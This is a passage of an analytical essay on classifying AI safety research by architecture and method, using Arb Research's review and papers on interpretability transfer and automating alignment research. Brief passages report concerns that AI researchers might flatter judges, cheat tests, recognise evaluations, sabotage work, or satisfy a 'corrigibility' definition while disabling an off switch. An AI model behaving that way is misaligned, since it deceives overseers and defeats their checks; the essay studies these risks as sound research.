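The second row is closest to the strict meaning of "foundational". It contains agent foundations, tiling agents, high-actuation spaces, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. The two corrigibility agendas (behaviour alignment theory and "other corrigibility") arguably belong there too, which would bring the total to seven agendas and 56 outputs.

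The Theory branch is an imperfect stand-in for mathematical work, even though the two groups are similar in size. The branch has nine agendas, and eight agendas in the table rely mainly on proof, but only six are in both groups. Agent foundations, high-actuation spaces and "other corrigibility" are in the Theory branch but rely mainly on informal argument. Debate and Guaranteed Safe AI rely mainly on proof but are outside the branch.

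The same problem affects estimates of how many people do the work. Arb Research gives rough staffing figures for eight of the nine Theory agendas (all but agent foundations), which add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers. Without the two agendas about current learning systems, the range is 8 to 53. Both ranges are small beside the more than 500 people Arb estimates for iterative alignment, so the correction matters more for comparisons between small fields. Some people may also be counted more than once, since Abram Demski, for example, is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents.

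### How the totals change with the debatable codings

"Other corrigibility" is the hardest agenda to place. In explaining it, Arb Research says that companies will probably build AGI with "something analogous to current pipelines", and three of the agenda's nine outputs have titles about neural networks or machine learning. But the grid classifies research by what it studies, not by what its authors expect companies to build, and several of the other titles concern the goals of agents in general. If the agenda were coded as current-paradigm research instead, the number of such agendas in the Theory branch would rise from two to three, and their share of the branch's outputs from 9 of 65 (14%) to 18 of 65 (28%).

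Asymptotic guarantees could move the other way, to architecture-neutral, because part of that agenda relies on theorems about debate that would hold for debaters of any design. That would leave heuristic explanations, with five outputs (8%), as the branch's only agenda about current systems. Moving heuristic explanations too would be a stretch. ARC's matching sampling principle covers any function with parameters, but the Shallow Review entry describes the agenda's purpose as explaining how neural networks behave.

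Other disputed cases are outside the Theory branch. Debate could go under the current paradigm because developers would use it to train neural networks. Guaranteed Safe AI could too, since the AI inside the safeguards may be an ordinary network. So could brain-like AGI, which would use a form of reinforcement learning, although nobody has invented that form yet. If all three were reclassified this way, along with "other corrigibility", the number of agendas that aren't about the current paradigm would fall from 11 to seven. If asymptotic guarantees and assistance games were reclassified as architecture-neutral instead, the number would rise to 13.

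The method column is also hard to code. In his essay, one of the ten outputs under agent foundations, Altair compares the field to the theory of computation. He adds that once people had the right definition of computation, they could make progress without checking against reality. On that view, agent foundations is mostly conceptual until it finds its definitions and mostly mathematical afterwards. Coding it as mainly proof would raise the number of mainly proof agendas from eight to nine. Coding natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory as mainly conceptual would instead lower the number to six.

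The data also contain errors. One paper on Thornley's shutdown proposal appears under both corrigibility agendas, so the 65 outputs in the Theory branch are at most 64 different works. The review's website lists four outputs for heuristic explanations, but the published post lists five. The outputs also vary greatly in size. One entry under the learning-theoretic agenda links to a whole category of forum posts, while others are single essays.

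A more worrying report came from a reader at AE Studio, a company whose research has its own entry in the review. The reader said the three outputs listed there had working links but titles that matched no real paper or post. The entry also cited a critique that apparently didn't exist, and its web address looked like a placeholder. The reader suspected a language model had invented these references. The reviewers say they gave language models only simple tasks and watched the results closely, but these mistakes evidently got through. That entry isn't among the 17 agendas here, but nobody knows how many other entries have similar problems.

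None of these changes would put all the mathematics about neural networks in the Theory branch. The exact totals are much less certain than that conclusion, so a difference of one or two agendas means very little.

### Combinations that seem empty

The merged labels cover only two of the grid's nine cells, so seven possible types of research have no label of their own. The next table shows how many of the 17 agendas fall into each cell, with each agenda classified only by its main method.

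| | Experiment | Proof | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Architecture-neutral | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| New design | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three combinations still look empty, for different reasons.

The gap for conceptual work on the current paradigm comes from giving each agenda a single place on the map. For example, the behaviour alignment theory agenda includes an essay on how memory would change the alignment of an AGI built from a language model. The essay is an informal argument about the current paradigm, but the rest of the agenda is mostly about agents in general. Classifying each output separately would fill the gap.

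Experiments on new designs may be missing partly because the reviewers used only public information. They separately list organisations that are active but published no technical safety work that year. A review like this one would not have included MIRI's 2017 experiments, though it might have named MIRI on such a list.

The gap in architecture-neutral experiments may be real. To support a claim about agents of any design, researchers would have to test several very different kinds of agent, and most have access only to neural networks.

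A tree built from existing research is bad at revealing gaps, because nobody creates a branch for work that doesn't exist. A list of problems drawn up in advance can reveal more of them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has such a list alongside its tree, and sorts the agendas by which of 13 alignment problems, published by David Dalrymple in 2023, they might help to solve. No agenda addresses the problem that plans good enough to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

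### What the review's tags record

The reviewers placed agendas in the tree and gave them three tags: the list of problems, the broad approach, and the target case, meaning how difficult alignment would have to be for the research to help. They adapted the last two tags from Ngo's axes.

There are four approaches. Engineering repeatedly improves a system's outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms that produce the outputs. The fourth, "maths/philosophy", provides concepts for the others. It includes both proofs and informal arguments, so it can't separate two of the grid's columns. The reviewers also applied it to only three of the nine Theory agendas, and not to agent foundations, which they classed as cognitive.

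None of the tags records which kind of AI the research is about. Nine agendas have exactly the same approach and target case, "cognitive" and "worst-case":

- Reverse engineering, extracting latent knowledge, causal abstractions and learning dynamics, which are about neural networks.
- Agent foundations, tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda, which are architecture-neutral.
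- Brain-like AGI, which is about a new design.

The same pair of tags therefore covers every row of the grid. It also covers every column, because reverse engineering is mostly experimental, the learning-theoretic agenda is mostly proofs, and work on brain-like AGI is mostly conceptual.

The list of problems doesn't help either. Its largest group contains 29 agendas that might stop goals from generalising badly to new situations. This group includes both agent foundations and removing harmful text from a language model's training data.

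The definitions of the target cases even rely on an unstated assumption about the type of AI. The optimistic case, for example, includes the assumptions that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that pretraining gives it good values. These make sense for a language model but are hard to apply to a theory of agents in general.

The agenda descriptions often include the missing information. Arb Research explains iterative alignment partly by the assumption that language models might scale to AGI, and high-actuation spaces by the possibility that later AI will run on something quite different from today's hardware. Readers can find these assumptions by reading each entry, but they can't sort the agendas by them.

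### Two maps with other categories

In 2025 a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published a taxonomy that doesn't separate theory from experiment, because most topics contain both. It has 27 topics in seven groups, plus an eighth group for related subjects such as fairness.

Organising by topic keeps a line of research together when its method changes. Mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation both fall under the topic of how strong optimisation leads to unintended behaviour, which could include the 2019 argument about learned optimisers, the CoinRun experiments and any later proofs. Debate falls under scalable oversight, so its theorems and its experiments with human judges would also share a topic.

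But the fifth group partly brings back the merged label. It contains agent foundations, formal verification, the automatic writing of safe programs, probabilistic models of cause and effect, and hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. These topics all use formal methods but concern different kinds of AI. A proof that a particular trained model is safe would be in the same group as a theory of how any agent should make decisions. Because the map deliberately leaves out method, it also can't show how much theoretical work the field does.

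The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, sorts problems largely by discipline, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Discipline is a fair guide to method, since complexity theorists mostly prove things and cognitive scientists run many experiments. But it's hard to tell from the discipline which AI architectures the work is about. A complexity theorist could study debate between AI systems of any design, or how well somebody could hide a backdoor in a neural network.

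Sorting by discipline is useful for bringing in people from outside the field. A game theorist can find suitable problems without knowing what "agent foundations" means. But it may scatter research on a single question. Someone interested in debate might have to look under complexity theory for the theorems and under cognitive science for studies of human judges.

The Alignment Project also shows that one map of the field can fit awkwardly into another. Arb Research includes it in an appendix of other reviews and taxonomies, but also lists the whole project as a single output of the control agenda.

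### The case for keeping a simple tree

Mapmakers can reply that a simple tree is easier to use. Arb Research wanted to help people look things up, find researchers to talk to and see what options a newcomer has. Someone who vaguely remembers a paper on lie detectors could find it much more easily under an obvious heading than in a grid with hundreds of papers in one cell.

The reviewers also anticipated some of the problem. They let a paper appear in several places, added cross-references between agendas, and said they might use a richer structure in future. More coding would take time that a small team may not have. The disputes over the 17 agendas suggest that some codes would be unreliable, and presenting them in a neat column could mislead readers who would have been more careful with a plain list.

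This is a good defence of the tree as a way to find things, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count research or look for gaps. The review can serve both uses because it already exists as a spreadsheet as well as a tree. The reviewers could leave every agenda where it is and add separate columns for architecture and method, allowing "mixed" or "unclear" as answers. If two people filled in the columns separately and published the entries they disagreed on, readers would know which totals to distrust.

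## Which decisions depend on the architecture assumed, and which on the method used?

Separate columns for architecture and method would be useful because people need them for different decisions. The architecture a result is about mostly determines whether the result will still hold if developers build advanced AI differently. The method mostly determines how people could find a mistake in the result, whom they would need to hire and how much of the work they could give to an AI.

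### Will a result carry over to other kinds of AI?

Researchers working on high-actuation spaces, one of the agendas in the Theory branch, warn that much current safety research may not carry over if AI's "substrate" changes, by which they mean whatever a system runs on, including its architecture and hardware. Their main examples are probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, and steering, which changes that activity to change what the model does. Both rely on AI being a series of large matrix multiplications, so they may not work if later AI runs on something quite different, such as hardware modelled on neurons.

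They compare this to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People can build a working computer inside the grid, but understanding in detail how a program runs there would do little to help someone debug the same program on a laptop.

The substrate can also change while the network stays the same. Suppose researchers have a good probe for detecting plans, and developers then let the model keep notes in a separate file. Part of the plan may now be in the file, which the probe doesn't cover.

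So far, the evidence comes from much smaller changes. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested tools designed for transformers on recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time and keep a compressed summary of it. Steering worked on these networks too, and simple probes could recover the right answer from a network that had learned to give wrong ones.

More detailed explanations don't carry over as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that descriptions of circuits in transformers don't apply directly to the image-recognition networks where circuit analysis began. For newer recurrent models, researchers still have to work out how the summary stores information and how to trace causes from one update to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also distinguishes methods that transfer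 from conclusions that transfer. A lie detector might work on a new architecture but find lies where it found none in the old one.

The most encouraging results come from moving interpretability tools between transformers. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved tools between 11 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One tool was a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that makes a model refuse even harmless requests when researchers add it to the model's own activity. They found it by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average activity on harmful ones. To move it, they ran two models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from the first model's activity to the second's, and applied the map to the direction.

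With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while a map fitted only on maths problems gave 2%. Random directions had almost no effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the two models' activity is linearly related on the prompts used for fitting, the transferred tool can be wrong only in the part that those prompts don't cover. The choice of prompts therefore matters. For example, suppose the activity has two dimensions and the direction is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the prompts vary only along the first dimension, the map can carry over only the 3, so its coverage is about 3/5.

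All 11 models are transformers, so these experiments can't establish what would happen with a different architecture. Fitting the map also requires running the second model, so nobody can prepare the map before that model exists.

A proof can depend on a particular architecture, just as an experimental result can. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites two theorems about how hard it is to check AI systems. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that, for transformers in which each attention unit looks at exactly one position in the text, verifying even simple properties is among the hardest problems a computer could solve with an exponential amount of memory. That theorem doesn't apply to an AI without attention units. Agarwal shows that if a system's architecture is general enough to run any program, no procedure can always decide whether the system has a given non-trivial alignment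 property. This result would also apply to any new architecture that was equally general.

Results about all architectures carry over more easily from one system to another, but they may leave out what matters in practice. Researchers working on high-actuation spaces criticize agent foundations for this, saying the field takes too little account of context. They compare agent foundations to the usual mathematical measure of an algorithm's speed, which ignores how much faster a graphics chip can multiply matrices. They think prosaic research has the opposite problem and depends too much on its context.

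Christiano expected much prosaic work to carry over to other architectures, and he seems to have been right about probes and steering on fairly similar networks. Nobody has comparable evidence about radically different hardware or ways of learning. A funder who expects a change that large has a reason to support architecture-neutral research, or people who could adapt existing tools quickly.

### How do people find mistakes?

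Repeating an experiment is the obvious way to check it, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI research and that researchers have little incentive to overturn published results. It recommends that several teams try to disprove each safety claim. These teams would need access to the models and often a lot of computing power.

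A mathematician can check a proof with much less equipment, and a computer can check it if somebody writes it in a formal language. But *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which describes AI agents that design algorithms and prove results about them, warns that gaps in the proofs may survive repeated review by other agents. The program may also differ subtly from the algorithm in the proof, and checking only the proof would not reveal the difference.

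Method affects where people can publish too, though Shimi's doubts about publishing MIRI's experiments suggest that architecture also matters.

### Which research could AI do safely?

In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith worries that human researchers will be too slow if AI starts improving itself quickly. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. To train such systems, people have to judge their work. If the judges can't tell good research from bad, an AI may learn to flatter them or cheat on tests.

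Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging work in sciences such as physics and biology because they can test interpretations with further experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. He would therefore start by automating alignment research that people can check with formal methods or, especially, experiments, and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

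This puts experiment and proof on the same side. It also puts some prosaic research on the other side, because Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual work. He says it would have counted as empirical if people could have tested it immediately. Someone using the merged labels would get both cases wrong. They would expect debate to be easy to automate because it was prosaic, and ARC's proofs about random networks to be hard to automate because they were theory.

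Proofs still depend on some conceptual work because, as Carlsmith points out, no formal method can check whether a definition fits the idea behind it. An AI could write a valid proof that a system was "corrigible" under a definition that let the system disable its off switch.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, find a similar problem with experiments. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Other tasks are fuzzy, including deciding what an experiment implies about a more advanced AI. People can't safely check that answer by releasing the AI, because it might cause a disaster.

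Combining results is also imprecise. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. If they always fail together, perhaps because the model recognises tests, all three will miss it once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect failures to be more correlated when AI systems do the research, because copies of a model share the same weights and training. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

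Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a case that an AI is safe takes some conceptual judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build good automated researchers without major conceptual advances that they can't test. Bowkis and colleagues think the parts that rely on such judgement could lead to a convincing but disastrously wrong verdict, even if no AI sabotages the research. Their argument weakens the contrast between experimental and conceptual research, since every experiment needs some interpretation, but being able to check the rest of an experiment is still an advantage.

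A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if an AI says a paper is missing an important idea, a person can consider the idea, but has nothing to check if the AI says nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, this is much like asking it for a better network architecture, so the problem needn't be worse in alignment than elsewhere. He also conceded that some of the assumptions behind his analysis may fail if automating research requires a new AI paradigm, so his forecast about method depends partly on architecture.

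### Three arguments that depend on the merged labels

Some people argue that too little time is left for agent foundations to affect how companies build advanced AI. This is a serious objection because the programme still has to find its basic concepts and then connect them to real machines. The objection doesn't by itself count against mathematics about current networks, which starts from systems that companies already use. That mathematics may also be too slow, but showing this would take a separate argument. A lack of time may be a bigger problem for experiments on new designs, because somebody would have to scale up the designs and persuade companies to adopt them.

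In 2023 the AI safety researcher David Manheim answered the argument about time by defending mathematical AI safety, treating foundational and mathematical research together. He argued that machine-learning researchers often investigate problems that foundational researchers had identified years earlier, that there might be more time than people feared, and that methods for aligning human-level AI might not work for superintelligence. He also thought that language-model safety was no longer badly short of money, and that people who were good at the mathematics wouldn't all be equally good at machine learning.

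A commenter asked for examples of foundational research that had helped. Manheim mentioned interpretability, much of which is meant to detect deception, and goal misgeneralisation, which he connected to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The commenter replied that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law wasn't mathematical, so these examples didn't justify favouring mathematics over other conceptual research. Manheim thought this interpreted "mathematical" too narrowly, but was content to call the work "foundational conceptual research" instead.

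The commenter was right about those examples. The same is true of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation. Manheim's best mathematical example was the quantiliser, but by his own account an earlier worry about Goodhart's law inspired it. His claim that foundational research has been useful holds if the name is changed, but it is then little help in deciding whether to fund mathematicians.

Manheim's other reasons support different kinds of research. More time helps any slow project, including an experimental one on a new design. Concern about superintelligence is a reason to want results that hold for very capable systems, whatever method produces them. His point about people's skills supports mathematics, but mathematicians could use the same skills to prove theorems about transformers. One reader added that mathematical work is cheap because it needs few programmers and little computing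 power. That is a reason to fund mathematics about any kind of AI.

The merged labels can also mislead people about careers. Shimi had to persuade three people he mentored that they needed advanced mathematics only for very specific projects. That is a small number, and he was writing in frustration, but their mistake is understandable. People can do useful conceptual work on agents in general without advanced mathematics, but may need a lot of it to explain today's networks if they join ARC.

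### One grant and two proposals

Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects. In the first, mathematicians would try to prove that a certain way of training transformers makes a particular kind of deception rare. In the second, a small team would build a prototype AI that kept its goals in a separate module, and test whether people could correct those goals.

Using the merged labels, the funder might file the proof under "foundational" and the prototype under "prosaic". If they thought time was short, they would then choose the prototype, even though the prototype, not the proof, depends on companies changing how they build AI. The table shows what the funder could learn by asking about architecture and method separately.

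| | Proof about transformers | Experiment on a new design |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture:** when would the result matter? | If advanced AI consists of transformers trained in roughly this way | If developers adopt this design or a similar one |
| **Architecture:** what could make it irrelevant? | A new architecture or training method | Companies keeping their existing designs |
| **Method:** how could it be wrong? | A gap in the proof or an unrealistic assumption | A bug or a faulty measurement |
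| **Method:** who could check it? | Other mathematicians, perhaps with a proof-checking program | A team that can rebuild the prototype |
| **Method:** what would the money buy? | Mostly mathematicians' time | Programmers' time and computing power |
| **Method:** what would still need judgement? | Whether the definition of deception is a good one | Whether a small prototype is a guide to a large system |

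Neither question tells the funder:

- how likely each team is to succeed
- how much a success would reduce the danger
- whether somebody else would pay for the project anyway
- whether the result would also help people build more powerful AI.

Probability estimates can change the decision. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will use the relevant kind of transformer, and a 10% chance that the mathematicians will find their proof. If these chances are independent, the project has a 6% chance of producing a result that matters. If the prototype has a 50% chance of working, but only a 5% chance of being adopted if it works, its overall chance is 2.5%.

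If the projects cost the same and their results would be equally valuable, the funder should choose the proof. If a success with the new design would be three times as valuable, the prototype is the better choice, by 7.5 to 6. The 5% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on how impressive the prototype turns out to be.
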